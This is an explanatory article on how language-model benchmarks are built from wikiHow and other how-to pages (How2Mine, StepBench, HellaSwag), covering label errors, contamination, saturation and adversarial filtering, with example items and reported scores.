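# Building Language-Model Benchmarks from How-To Articles, and Why Benchmarks Wear Out Before They Are Checked

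## What how-to articles offer a test maker

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Writing the items by hand takes a long time, but how-to articles already contain procedures, each made up of a goal and an ordered list of steps that achieves it. A page on descaling a kettle, for example, lists the steps in order, and software can turn those steps into questions. Two recent papers did this on a large scale. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) gathered procedures from all over the web, and *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) took them from the how-to site wikiHow.

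One of the StepBench procedures is for making cake flour out of all-purpose flour. Lightly reworded, it goes:

1. Measure out a level cup of all-purpose flour.
2. Take two tablespoons of it away.
3. Put two tablespoons of cornstarch in their place.
4. Sift the two together five times.

An item is one question or task in a benchmark, along with whatever a tester needs to score it. A test maker can write at least five items from these four lines.

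| Item | What the model receives | What it has to return |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | The title, steps 1, 2 and 4 with a gap, and four candidate steps | The candidate about cornstarch |
| Wrong step | The whole list, with one step swapped for a step from another cake procedure | The number of the step that does not belong |
| Order | The four steps, shuffled | The original order |
| Next step | The title and steps 1 and 2 | A third step, in the model's own words |
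| Whole procedure | The title alone | A full list of steps |

The first three have a recorded answer, so a few lines of code can mark them. Most of the work in making them goes into the distractors, which are wrong options or inserted wrong steps that have to look plausible.

The last two are harder to mark. When Rahmani and colleagues gave the cake-flour title to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, it wrote five steps: measure the flour, sift it, sift it again through a finer mesh, repeat a few more times, and store it in an airtight container. The steps read well but omit the cornstarch, so they produce only sifted all-purpose flour. Asked how to check how long a Linux computer has been running, the same model gave the command `uptime` where the wikiHow page has `uptime -p`, but its answer also works. Counting shared words is a poor way to separate the two cases, and Rahmani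 and colleagues instead use a judge model, a language model that scores another model's free-form answer.

The judge compares the answer with the reference procedure taken from the source page and checks for a critical failure, which is an error serious enough to prevent the goal or make the instructions unusable. The flour answer failed and the Linux answer passed. The reference is meant to be one good method among several. For example, putting two tablespoons of cornstarch in an empty cup and filling the rest with flour gives much the same mixture, so the judge should accept it.

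### What can go wrong with an item

A label error is an item whose recorded answer or reference is wrong, or which has no single right answer. Chang and colleagues illustrate critical failures with an example that may itself be a label error. The goal is to sell a share of a jointly owned apartment by the required legal procedure, and the reference includes a 30-day wait while the co-owners decide whether to buy. The judge failed a model for leaving out the wait. But the 30 days come from whatever law the page's author had in mind, and the goal doesn't specify a country, so the model's answer might be fine under a different law.

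Recipes have a similar problem with order, since many of their steps can be swapped. Anika and Miah (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Reasoning Over Ordered Procedural Steps*, tried to screen out such recipes by asking a model twice whether each recipe's order mattered and keeping the recipe only if both answers were yes.

Contamination is a model's exposure, before or during a test, to the items, their answers or the documents they came from. It is close to the norm for how-to benchmarks. Chang and colleagues drew their pages from DCLM, a web crawl that researchers prepared for training language models. A model trained on the cake-flour page may reproduce the cornstarch substitution yet be unable to work out one it has never seen.

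A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and the scores no longer separate them. When StepBench appeared in 2026, the judge already passed 92.1% of the whole procedures that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol wrote. The next best configuration scored 84.5%, so the scores still separated those two, but a stronger model could beat GPT-5.6-sol by less than eight points.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability its makers say it measures. The same model, GPT-5.6-sol, restored the exact order of shuffled steps in only 63.0% of procedures. Taken at face value, the two results mean that it writes a working procedure from scratch far more reliably than it sorts the steps of an existing one, which would be strange. Part of the reason is surely that the ordering score measures agreement with one author's sequence, and Rahmani and colleagues themselves point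 out that a different order need not be invalid. A lenient judge could also account for some of the gap.

### Where the procedures come from

Jack Herrick founded wikiHow in 2005 as a site that readers can edit, and by the end of 2021 it held more than 235,000 articles. Its format suits a test maker unusually well because each title states a goal, and the article often gives several methods, each with its own ordered steps written as commands. The site also sorts its articles into categories. Rahmani and colleagues covered 81 categories, including Android phones and garden pests, and their 3,637 articles contained 10,305 methods. The procedures left after filtering are short, with a median of four steps and about seven words per step.

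wikiHow also publishes some evidence of who stands behind an article. Bolotova, Blinov and colleagues (2023), in *WikiHowQA*, put the average number of reviewers at 16. Of the 2,920 articles behind the final StepBench procedures, 96.1% name a subject expert as co-author. A separate editorial tag marks 990 of them as fact-checked by staff and 658 as approved by an expert, and for 59 it records that staff physically carried out the instructions. Rahmani and colleagues are careful about all this. They treat neither signal as proof of correctness, and an article without any tag could still enter the benchmark.

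Licensing also complicates the choice of articles. wikiHow text from before 24 March 2025 carries a Creative Commons licence that allows non-commercial reuse with attribution. Later text does not carry this licence, but test makers want the newest articles because models are less likely to have been trained on them.

Other sites are more specialised. Instructables hosts build-it-yourself projects, and recipe sites offer huge numbers of short procedures in a regular form. Chang and colleagues drew on a web crawl, DCLM, instead of individual sites. They used an automatic classifier to find tutorials and how-to guides, and from 980,000 of those pages they extracted 351,162 procedures, covering about 189,000 web domains. The procedures are spread widely across sites. Instructables supplies the most in electronics (1,348) and in home and hobbies (1,083), and Recipe-finder.com and food.com lead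 in food. wikiHow supplies the most in law, fashion and health, but less than 1% of the procedures overall.

The drawback of that breadth is that most of these pages have no expert flag or editorial tag. The pool contains 183 home-and-hobby procedures from eHow, which pays freelancers by the article and which critics often call a content farm. The religion category includes 117 procedures from spellsofmagic.com, and it is hard to say what a correct reference would mean for those.

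Researchers were already mining how-to pages in 2017, when the Max Planck Institute for Informatics built *HowToKB* from wikiHow. This knowledge base links each task to its parent task, the sub-tasks before and after it, and the tools it needs. In 2018, Koupaee and Wang turned wikiHow into a large dataset for automatic summarisation. WikiHowQA pairs 11,746 how-to questions with human-written answers and 74,527 supporting documents, the web pages that the articles cite.

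### How often people ask

People do ask chatbots how-to questions. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted a representative sample of ChatGPT use up to July 2025 by topic. Chang and colleagues, citing that study, report that how-to advice made up about 8.5% of use and ranked fourth among 23 categories. They estimate that this amounts to tens or hundreds of millions of exchanges a day.

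Chang and colleagues give the 8.5% as a share of conversations, but David Deming, a co-author, explains in *ChatGPT really does offer mundane...* that the classifier, GPT-5, labelled single messages, with up to ten earlier ones as context. The how-to category also leaves out health, fitness and beauty (5.7%), programming (4.2%) and cooking (0.9%), which were counted separately. Since how-to benchmarks are full of recipes and exercises, 8.5% probably understates how much of ChatGPT's use resembles their items. However, Chang and colleagues ran the same kind of classification on two public collections of chat logs and found less how-to advice, 5.5% in one and 3.4% in the other. They attribute the difference to the logs coming from open test sites rather than a finished product.

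### Instructions that nobody can run

In programming, a tester can check an answer by running the code against tests, whether or not it resembles a model solution.

Formal planning has the same advantage. PlanBench (Valmeekam et al., 2023) has a formal model of every permitted action, so a program can check whether a plan reaches its goal. The Embodied Agent Interface (Li et al., 2024) goes further and runs the language model's actions in a simulated household, where the resulting state shows whether a step was missing, superfluous or out of place. But these tests are limited to a fixed list of actions, so they don't cover tasks such as selling an apartment.

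Chang and colleagues call such procedures executable and contrast them with descriptive ones, where the model only describes actions that someone else would have to take. Nearly everything on a how-to site is descriptive. To test the references in their 7,000-item benchmark properly, people would have to treat real cases of head lice, wait out the 30 days with a notary, and do a lot of baking, which nobody is going to do. Even wikiHow, which has a paid staff and an obvious interest in being right, had physically tested only 2% of the articles behind StepBench.

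So the source text serves as the truth. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not regard the reference as "a perfect ground-truth solution" and that its mistakes may affect their scores. Rahmani and colleagues tell their judge that the reference is guaranteed to achieve the goal, and to use outside knowledge as little as possible. This is reasonable, because the verdicts of a judge that relies on its own opinions are hard to reproduce and may be wrong in ways nobody can trace. But when the source text is mistaken, a model can lose the point for a correct answer.

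Human-written how-to text is not obviously better than what models produce, so it is unclear how far to trust the page. Bolotova and colleagues showed people pairs of answers to 100 how-to questions, one from wikiHow and one from text-davinci-003, a 2022 OpenAI model that was given relevant passages. The readers preferred the model's answer 56 times and wikiHow's 15 times, with 29 ties. When the model didn't have the passages, they preferred wikiHow's answer 53 times to 18. Preference is weak evidence of correctness, since a fluent answer can win and still be wrong, and these answers were summaries, not full lists of steps. Still, by 2023 it was no longer safe to assume that a model couldn't write a better answer than wikiHow's, and models have improved a great deal since.

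It is still unclear how good test items can be when software makes them from pages that hardly anyone has verified, and whether people can check those items before every strong model passes them. After that point, correcting the answer key does little to help compare the models.

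## From web pages to clean procedures

Chang and colleagues turned 980,000 web pages into 351,162 procedures with a pipeline called How2Mine, in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 does nearly all the reading and editing. This cost $5,717, or about 1.6 cents per procedure. At that rate, the 7,000 procedures in their benchmark, How2Bench, cost about $114.

How2Mine selects web pages with WebOrganizer, a pair of classifiers that Wettig and colleagues published in 2025. One classifier labels each page by format, and How2Mine keeps only tutorials and how-to guides. The other labels each page by topic. How2Mine takes 70,000 pages from each of 14 topics, so religion and industrial work get as many pages as food and health. How2Bench keeps the same balance, with 500 procedures per topic. Qwen3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, passed 59.6% of the education and jobs items but only 25.8% of the industrial ones,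 so a different mix of topics would have changed its overall score.

GPT-4.1 then reads each page and looks for a process of at least three steps in which later steps depend on earlier ones. If it finds one, it returns a goal and a list of steps, which it may reword. The prompt limits each step to a single action, without the reason for it, so this stage removes most of a page's explanations.

The next two rules don't need a language model. The first rejects procedures with fewer than 5 steps or more than 15, to avoid trivial and overly complicated tasks. The second rejects repetitive procedures. A program splits the steps into overlapping runs of two, three and four words and, for each length, calculates the fraction of runs that repeat an earlier one. It rejects the procedure if that fraction reaches 40% for two-word runs, 35% for three-word runs or 30% for four-word runs. For example,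 five steps of five words each contain 20 two-word runs. If three of the steps are identical and nothing else repeats, eight of the 20 runs are repeats, which is exactly 40%, so the program rejects the procedure. The rule mainly catches faulty extractions in which GPT-4.1 wrote nearly the same phrase over and over.

### Six kinds of procedure that How2Mine drops

GPT-4.1 reads the remaining procedures again and drops any that fit one of six descriptions.

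| What it drops | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks tied to a named person, organisation, website or product | Making a pivot table in Microsoft Excel | The right answer can change over time, and a judge needs to know the product |
| Pure mathematics | Finding the square root of 144 | A calculation checks the result better than a judge of instructions can |
| Steps in a software interface | Running an installation command in a terminal | The right step depends on what is on the screen, and interfaces change |
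| Open-ended creative work | Writing a poem about autumn | Good results differ widely, and choosing between them is a matter of taste |
| Lists with no real order | Donating clothes, selling old gadgets, sorting papers | Step-by-step checking makes little sense if the steps can go in any order |
| Unreasonable procedures | How to fail an exam | A bad reference adds errors to the scores |

Most of these reasons are about scoring. Chang and colleagues kept the kinds of procedures that a judge model can score from the text alone.

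The filter doesn't catch everything. The paper prints one finished record for each topic, and the health record is a routine for preventing leg ulcers: wearing compression stockings, exercising, putting lotion on the legs while checking them for sores, and treating any sores with ointment. Most of these steps could go in any order. Another printed record, a laboratory procedure for copying DNA, names a branded enzyme and a branded measuring kit.

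### Rewriting the goal and the steps

The paper's main text describes the next stage as a rewrite of the goal, but the prompt also changes the steps. It instructs GPT-4.1 to delete opening steps that only gather materials, pick one branch wherever the page offers a choice, and merge runs of very small steps. GPT-4.1 must also turn instructions about what *not* to do into positive ones, or remove them, so a page that warns against mixing two cleaning products could easily lose the warning. The DNA record has only four steps, one below the minimum, probably because the steps were counted before this rewrite.

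GPT-4.1 also narrows the goal until the listed steps are the only natural way to reach it. Someone might ask a chatbot how to make glazed nuts, but the goal in the How2Mine record is to make spiced nuts with a crisp candy glaze in a Crock Pot. GPT-4.1 then lists the tools and materials that the steps mention, and the tested model receives this list along with the exact number of steps to write. Chang and colleagues accept that this may not reflect real use, but they do it to leave fewer valid answers and make scores easier to compare.

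The list can also give models ideas for their answers. One record, on stamping a picture in a journaling Bible, starts with peeling the stamp off a plastic sheet. Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5 both used the sheet to protect other pages from ink, presumably because it was on the list and they had to use it somehow.

More seriously, quantities can go missing. CDKitchen's *Sugared Pecans or Walnuts* is nearly the same recipe as the glazed nuts, though it may not be the page that GPT-4.1 read. It calls for a pound of nuts, half a cup of butter, half a cup of powdered sugar and measured amounts of four spices, but the How2Mine record has none of these amounts. Recipe pages usually put amounts in an ingredient list above the steps, but How2Mine extracts only the steps, and its prompt for the materials list includes an instruction to ignore measurements. The judge failed one model's recipe for leaving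 out cooking times and heat settings, which the reference includes, but neither the recipe nor the reference gives an amount of sugar.

In the final check, GPT-4.1 answers four questions about each record: whether the steps achieve the goal, whether they form a single sequence, whether they avoid specific names that need outside context, and whether they are more or less the only way to achieve the goal. Chang and colleagues don't report how many records fail. Since the same model has already extracted, filtered and rewritten the procedure, a mistake that it can't recognise will probably survive this check.

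The question about names may also help explain why the apartment procedure never mentions a country. A legal procedure that names its legal system is more likely to fail the check than one that doesn't, although a record about checking U.S. passports got through.

### Losses at each stage, and a yield that doesn't add up

Chang's team also tried the pipeline on other kinds of web page to see where procedures are easiest to find. The table gives the share of the original pages that remain after each of the first three stages. The last column covers only the procedures that reached the six exclusions and gives the share that GPT-4.1 dropped.

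| Page format | Pages | After extraction | After length and repetition rules | After the six exclusions | Dropped by the exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorials and how-to guides | 140,000 | 86.87% | 70.46% | 24.46% | 65% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 140,000 | 49.02% | 31.75% | 17.67% | 44% |
| Knowledge articles | 140,000 | 35.47% | 23.72% | 16.54% | 30% |
| Academic writing | 122,439 | 29.20% | 23.21% | 16.29% | 30% |
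| Personal blogs | 140,000 | 34.48% | 25.41% | 14.26% | 44% |
| Non-fiction writing | 140,000 | 33.65% | 24.80% | 13.65% | 45% |

Out of every 100 tutorial pages, about 13 have no usable procedure, another 16 fail the length or repetition rules, and the six exclusions remove 46. Tutorials still yield the most, but the exclusions remove a much larger share of them than of any other format. This is probably because so many tutorials are about software and particular products, but that is a guess, since the paper doesn't report how many pages each exclusion removed.

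The 24.46% is hard to reconcile with the headline figures. At that rate, 980,000 tutorial pages would give about 240,000 procedures, and the two later stages shouldn't add any. But How2Mine produced 351,162, a yield of about 36%. Pages with several procedures can't account for the gap, because the extraction prompt returns only one per page. The comparison may have used a stricter version of the filter or a different sample of pages, but the paper's text doesn't explain the difference.

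The number of requests is also odd. Chang and colleagues report 252,000 requests to GPT-4.1 for the whole run, although extraction alone should need one for each of the 980,000 pages. This makes the cost a little uncertain. If every page had needed its own request at the same average price, the bill would still have been very cheap, at about $22,000, or a little over six cents per procedure.

### How StepBench edits wikiHow

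Rahmani and colleagues started from pages already written as steps, so they didn't need an extraction stage. They split their 3,637 wikiHow articles into 10,305 methods and treated each method as a candidate. GPT-4.1 then answered yes or no to whether the method was a well-defined task that its steps would accomplish. This removed items such as collections of advice laid out as steps, and left 6,944 candidates. A second stage, step curation, left 6,885. These come from 2,920 articles, so about a fifth of the articles contributed nothing. The paper doesn't give a cost, but two short prompts for each of about 10,000 methods can't have cost much.

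In step curation, GPT-4.1 deletes every step that it judges not strictly necessary and reorders the rest if it judges the original order wrong. StepBench then uses this edited version of the wikiHow page as the reference procedure for scoring a model's answer. If GPT-4.1 has changed the order, a model that gives the wikiHow author's original order would lose the point on an ordering item.

Rahmani and colleagues don't report how many procedures lost steps or had them moved, so it isn't clear how often this happens. They released the intermediate files, so someone else could count. They suggest that step curation discarded only 59 candidates partly because wikiHow's articles are well reviewed. The low number is weak evidence of the articles' quality, because this stage repairs procedures instead of rejecting them, so even one that GPT-4.1 changed heavily is kept. Human annotators judged 81.5%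 of a sample of the edited procedures to be correct.

Step curation also makes the steps shorter. A wikiHow step usually has a headline sentence followed by some explanation. GPT-4.1 receives both but is prompted to return only the headline.

### A cake-flour page, step by step

wikiHow's *Make Cake Flour* is a good page for following the process through. It may not be the page behind StepBench's cake-flour record, which has slightly different wording, but it describes the same substitution. It has an introduction, two methods, three reader questions with answers, a list of equipment and a byline that credits wikiHow staff instead of an outside expert. The first method, lightly reworded, is:

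1. Put a cup of all-purpose flour in a mixing bowl.
2. Take out two tablespoons.
3. Add two tablespoons of cornstarch.
4. Sift the two together. Mix them thoroughly if you want light and fluffy cake flour.
5. Carry on with your baking recipe.

StepBench's pipeline would extract the two methods and drop the introduction and reader questions. Step 5 isn't part of making cake flour, so GPT-4.1 should delete it. Step 4 would lose its second sentence. The four remaining steps match the StepBench record almost line for line, except that the record includes an instruction to sift five times. On this page, that number appears only in a reader's question and its answer, so a record made from the page wouldn't include it.

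The second method, which starts with the cornstarch and tops up the cup with flour, would become a separate procedure with its own reference.

How2Mine, by contrast, takes only one procedure from each page, so it would drop at least one method. The first method has exactly five steps, the minimum, but the fifth is filler about carrying on with the recipe. If GPT-4.1 leaves out the filler during extraction, as it should, the procedure has only four steps, and How2Mine discards it. If GPT-4.1 keeps the filler, the procedure passes the step count, and the later rewrite can then delete the filler.

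At least half of StepBench's procedures have four steps or fewer, so they would also fail How2Mine's step-count requirement. Some have only one step, so they can't be used for an ordering question.

Length also affects how hard a benchmark is. Pooling results from seven models, Chang and colleagues found that each extra step in the reference lowered the odds of a passing answer by about a fifth. This probably helps explain why the model Qwen3 32B passes 46.0% of How2Bench but 73.8% of the whole procedures in StepBench. Length is unlikely to be the only reason, though, because the two tests also use different judges, and How2Bench fixes the number of steps and limits each one to a short sentence.

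### How much the editorial record is worth

How2Mine draws on many websites that nobody vetted. In contrast, nearly all of StepBench's source articles have an expert co-author, and wikiHow's reviewers fact-checked, approved or tested 58.5% of them.

That editorial record is about the published article, and GPT-4.1 edited the procedure afterwards. An expert who approved an article approved all of its steps, in their original order and with their explanations. The staff who tested an article had the explanations too. If GPT-4.1 removes a step that looks optional, such as letting a first coat of paint dry, the expert's approval no longer covers the remaining steps. The record is still useful because a good source makes a good reference more likely.

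Using one site also means that every reference shares wikiHow's house style, and a bad habit of its editors could affect thousands of items. The licence may be a problem too. Rahmani and colleagues date their crawl to February 2025 in one place and to no later than 10 April 2025 in another. If the later date is right, some of the text could be too new for wikiHow's Creative Commons licence.

wikiHow is probably the better source of correct references. But the web crawl covers more specialised work, such as cutting a textured band into metal on a lathe or waterproofing a basement, and a fault on one site affects only a small part of the benchmark.

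### What the filters leave untested

How2Mine filters out software tasks in two ways. Its 14 topics don't include software (or games or personal finance), and two of its six exclusion rules then drop tasks that involve an interface or a named product. By contrast, the two largest categories in StepBench are Android, with 286 procedures, and Computers and Electronics, with 271. How2Mine's rules would exclude StepBench's records for blurring the background in Zoom's mobile app and for checking how long a Linux computer has been running.

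People often ask chatbots questions like these, though it's hard to say how often because the figures from Chatterji and colleagues don't separate help with an app from other how-to advice. But a high score on How2Bench is not much evidence that a model can guide someone through Excel or their phone's settings.

The Zoom record illustrates a good argument for leaving such tasks out. The instruction in its reference is to tap either "Virtual Background" or "Background and Filters", apparently because the menu's name varies between versions of the app. If Zoom changes the menu again, a model with up-to-date knowledge could give the right answer and fail. The cake-flour recipe won't go out of date like that. Still, people ask chatbots for software help too often to ignore it, and a benchmark that includes it needs a way to update the references.

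StepBench's mix of tasks is no guide to what people ask, either. It has 180 procedures about putty, dough and slime, but only 163 about food and entertaining and 134 about finance and business. The mix also affects its scores. Averaged over all model configurations tested, the judge passed 67% of whole procedures for Android tasks, 47% for slime and 40% for games.

Both pipelines also favour tasks with a single path. How2Mine's rewrite picks one branch where a page has "if this happens, do that" instructions, and StepBench's step curation removes optional variations. A lot of practical advice needs such branches. If a car won't start, for example, the next step depends on whether the engine turns over and whether the lights come on. A benchmark of single-path procedures doesn't test whether a model can give this kind of conditional advice.

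## Multiple-choice and ordering questions made from procedures

Some questions made from a procedure need no judge model, because the program that hides or shuffles the steps also records the answer. The difficulty is making sure the recorded answer is the only right one.

### Choosing and ordering wikiHow steps

*Reasoning about Goals, Steps, and Temporal Ordering with WikiHow* (Zhang, Lyu and Callison-Burch, 2020) makes three kinds of question from a collection of 112,505 wikiHow articles. Step questions give the model a goal and four candidate steps, and the model picks the step that helps achieve the goal. If the goal is preventing coronavirus, the right step is washing your hands, and the wrong ones include clapping your hands. Goal questions give one step and four candidate goals. Ordering questions give a goal and two neighbouring steps, such as washing and drying silver, and the model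 picks the one that comes first.

Random wrong steps would make the questions too easy, so Zhang and colleagues looked for wrong steps that resembled the right one. They used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to turn the verbs in each step into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar meanings. For each right step, they used as wrong answers the three steps from other wikiHow categories whose vectors were closest to its own.

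The program picks all three wrong steps for their similarity to the right one, so the right one tends to be the most similar to the others, and a model could learn to find it without reading the goal. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues picked one of the four steps at random, made it the right answer, and replaced the goal with the one that step came from. A model that sees only the four steps should then do no better than chance.

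Another problem for ordering questions is that many wikiHow articles list tips that can be followed in any order. For example, the steps for staying healthy include getting enough sleep and eating well, and neither has to come first. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,000 hand-labelled articles to recognise those with ordered steps. It classified only about 40% of all articles as ordered, and they used those to make the ordering questions.

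Some of the options meant to be wrong were still correct. One question gave the step "practice swings" and expected the goal of playing golf, but another option was playing the drums, and drummers can practise swinging their sticks. Zhang and colleagues therefore had three crowd workers answer each question in a sample, and kept a question only if all three chose the recorded answer.

| Question | Sampled | Kept | Best model | People |
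|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step for a goal | 4,800 | 2,250 (47%) | 88.2% | 96.5% |
| Goal for a step | 4,800 | 1,703 (35%) | 82.0% | 98.0% |
| Order of two steps | 9,300 | 3,100 (33%) | 83.5% | 97.5% |

RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored highest of the models after training on the questions that the crowd workers hadn't checked. It scored 8 to 16 points below people, which the paper rounds to 10 to 20. But the human scores are inflated, because the test kept only questions for which three people had already given the recorded answer.

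Over half of the sampled questions failed the check. Some of them were surely fine and failed only because a worker made a mistake. But for mistakes alone to remove two thirds of the ordering questions, each worker would have to get about 30% of them wrong, assuming independent mistakes. It seems more likely that many of the discarded questions had no single right answer.

### Adversarial filtering

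*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) also draws on wikiHow, but its task is to choose the ending that continues a passage. Each question has up to three sentences of context and four endings, one from the source and three written by a language model. About 45,000 of the 70,000 questions use wikiHow text, and the rest use video captions.

Machine-written text often gives itself away. On SWAG, an earlier benchmark built from video captions, BERT chose the right ending 86.7% of the time, and it still managed 74.8% when it saw only the endings. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, had already tried to prevent this with a method called adversarial filtering, which HellaSwag repeats with stronger models. It works like this:

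1. A language model writes many wrong endings for each context. For SWAG it wrote 1,023.
2. A program assigns a few of them to each question. HellaSwag's wikiHow questions had five at a time.
3. The program splits the questions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
4. It trains a classifier on the 80% to tell real endings from generated ones.
5. It runs the classifier on the other 20%. Where the classifier easily spots a generated ending, the program swaps it for an unused one that the classifier finds more convincing.
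6. It goes back to step 3 with a new random split, and stops when the classifier's accuracy no longer falls.

HellaSwag used OpenAI's original GPT as the generator and BERT-Large as the classifier. On the wikiHow questions, BERT-Large's accuracy fell from between 70% and 90% to about 40%, where chance is 25%.

Crowd workers then saw the real ending mixed with five generated ones. The program replaced generated endings that the workers found realistic and kept the three they liked least. On the finished test, BERT-Large scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%. Zellers and colleagues attributed the gap to a "Goldilocks zone" of text length and complexity. In this zone, they argued, people find generated endings ridiculous, but the best models of the time couldn't distinguish them from real ones.

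### An audit of HellaSwag

Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for faults in all 10,042 questions of HellaSwag's public validation set, giving it the ending labeled correct for each question.

| Fault | All questions | wikiHow questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense in the wrong endings | 84.5% | 90.9% |
| Ungrammatical context | 39.7% | 12.9% |
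| Grammar errors in the wrong endings | 39.4% | 37.5% |
| Another ending just as good as the recorded one | 21.1% | 16.3% |
| No sensible ending | 4.1% | 1.2% |
| Wrong recorded answer | 3.7% | 2.8% |

Some of these rates depend heavily on the annotator. Chizhov and colleagues revised the paper in 2026 as *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the annotator, and the share of questions with several right endings was only 8.0%. They also had two people label 100 questions. The two annotators agreed on the best ending 86% of the time, but they agreed on whether a question had an implausible wrong ending only 40% of the time, and their lists of equally good endings hardly overlapped.

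In another test in the same paper, which needed no annotator, Chizhov and colleagues removed the context and gave the models only the endings. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same, and the result was similar when they replaced the context with placeholder Latin. The context may still be useful in some of those questions, because a model may be able to reach the same answer either by using the context or from the endings alone. Accuracy is easier to interpret. Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 92% with the context and 70% without it. All ten models in the study got the same 18% of the questions right without the context.

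A hint of this appeared in 2020, when Zhang and colleagues pointed out that BERT could get 41% on HellaSwag from the endings alone, not far below the 47.3% that BERT-Large scored with the context.

In the 2025 version of the audit, Chizhov and colleagues proposed a cleaned subset called GoldenSwag, with 1,525 questions, or 15.2% of the validation set. They dropped questions with most of the faults above and questions whose endings differed a lot in length. They also dropped any question that at least seven of the ten models had answered correctly without the context. On the remaining questions, the smaller models did worse than chance when the context was missing, partly because the same models' answers had been used to choose which questions to drop. The 2026 version no longer includes the proposal.

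### How filtering can select for faults

Adversarial filtering keeps a generated ending if the classifier labels it as real. The test maker wants nonsensical endings that the classifier can't detect, but the filter also keeps perfectly good endings, because the classifier can't distinguish the two. Each good ending gives the question a second right answer.

In SWAG, crowd workers rated 33.3% of the generated endings they saw after filtering as likely continuations. Zellers and colleagues removed a generated ending if a worker thought it was the best of the six or called it gibberish, but an ending rated merely likely could stay in the test as a wrong answer.

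HellaSwag's human check was stricter and probably caused the opposite problem. The classifier favoured endings that BERT mistook for real ones, and the crowd workers then favoured the ones that looked worst to people, so the endings that passed both were mostly absurd in ways that BERT couldn't detect. This made the test hard for BERT, but a stronger model can detect the absurdity as well as a person can and rule out the wrong endings without reading the context. That would explain the 90.9% rate of nonsense in the wikiHow questions and Qwen's 70% without context.

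Experimental evidence also suggests that this kind of filtering tends to keep doubtful questions. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied AFLite, a related method that removes whole questions when simple classifiers can answer them. They applied it to four existing datasets, using 18 different models as the filter. The questions that remained were disproportionately ones on which human annotators had disagreed. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with one of the strongest models. The ranking of the models also depended on which model was the filter.

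AFLite removes questions instead of rewriting their endings, and disagreement between annotators doesn't prove that the recorded answer is wrong. So the study doesn't measure how many of HellaSwag's faults come from filtering. It does support the general worry that test makers who pick questions because models fail them also pick faulty ones.

### StepBench's four tasks with fixed answers

StepBench takes its wrong options from other wikiHow procedures, so bad machine-written prose shouldn't reveal which options are wrong. Rahmani and colleagues turned their 6,885 procedures into four tasks with fixed answers. T2, T3 and T4 are missing-step, wrong-step and order questions like the ones made from the cake-flour recipe. T1 is the same as T2, except that the missing step is always the last one.

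A program finds distractors by comparing vectors for whole steps, much as Zhang and colleagues did with verbs. Each T1 or T2 question has three distractors. The step-similar distractor is the step from another task that is closest to the hidden step. The in-category distractor is the step from another procedure in the same category that is closest to the original procedure as a whole. The out-of-category distractor comes from the same search in a different category, and Rahmani and colleagues include it as an easy attention check. T3 uses an in-category step, so the model can't identify it by topic alone.

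This may bring back the clue that Zhang and colleagues removed. Because the hidden step and its step-similar distractor are so alike, a model could look for the two most similar options and guess between them. Testing the model without the procedure, as in the HellaSwag test, would show whether that works.

The table gives the results, as percentages, for all 14 configurations of the 12 models. The score in the last column includes partial credit for orders close to the reference.

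| Model | T1 last | T2 missing | T3 wrong | T4 exact order | T4 closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 75.7 | 73.6 | 66.5 | 63.0 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, temperature 0 | 78.8 | 78.2 | 71.1 | 58.7 | 73.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, temperature 1 | 77.4 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 59.4 | 76.6 |
| Command A Reasoning | 67.9 | 43.9 | 60.5 | 51.8 | 74.1 |
| Command A | 65.5 | 59.1 | 61.2 | 44.3 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking | 65.4 | 43.6 | 58.4 | 49.6 | 72.4 |
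| Qwen3 32B | 62.7 | 30.5 | 57.3 | 48.6 | 72.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.0 | 47.2 | 57.4 | 47.1 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 53.9 | 24.9 | 56.9 | 45.3 | 70.3 |
| GLM-4 9B | 54.3 | 28.3 | 53.9 | 38.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 28.2 | 23.5 | 51.5 | 39.8 | 66.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 26.3 | 48.0 | 16.0 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 42.4 | 28.2 | 49.9 | 35.2 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 25.4 | 28.2 | 49.7 | 38.0 | 65.2 |

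Guessing gives 25% on T1 and T2. Six of the smaller configurations are within four points of that on T2, although they find the wrong step in T3 about half the time. Qwen3 14B drops from 53.9% on T1 to 24.9% on T2, which is odd because the two tasks are nearly the same. The cause might be the prompt, where the requested "step index" could mean either the number of the chosen option or the position of the gap. A weaker model could easily return the wrong one. This is only a guess, but if it is right, part of the T2 score measures how well a model interprets the prompt.

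A model's score can depend on how it has to answer, even when the right answer stays the same. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), all six models in one comparison did better on HellaSwag when testers scored each ending separately than when they presented all the endings together. Chizhov and colleagues found the reverse for Qwen 2.5 32B, which scored 92% when shown all four endings together and 84% when they compared the probability it gave to each.

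StepBench also marks a reply wrong if its software can't read it. Gemini 3 Flash gave 440 unreadable replies on T4 at temperature 0, the setting that makes its output most predictable, and only 57 at temperature 1. But its exact-order score was nearly the same at both settings, so formatting probably doesn't explain much of its shortfall.

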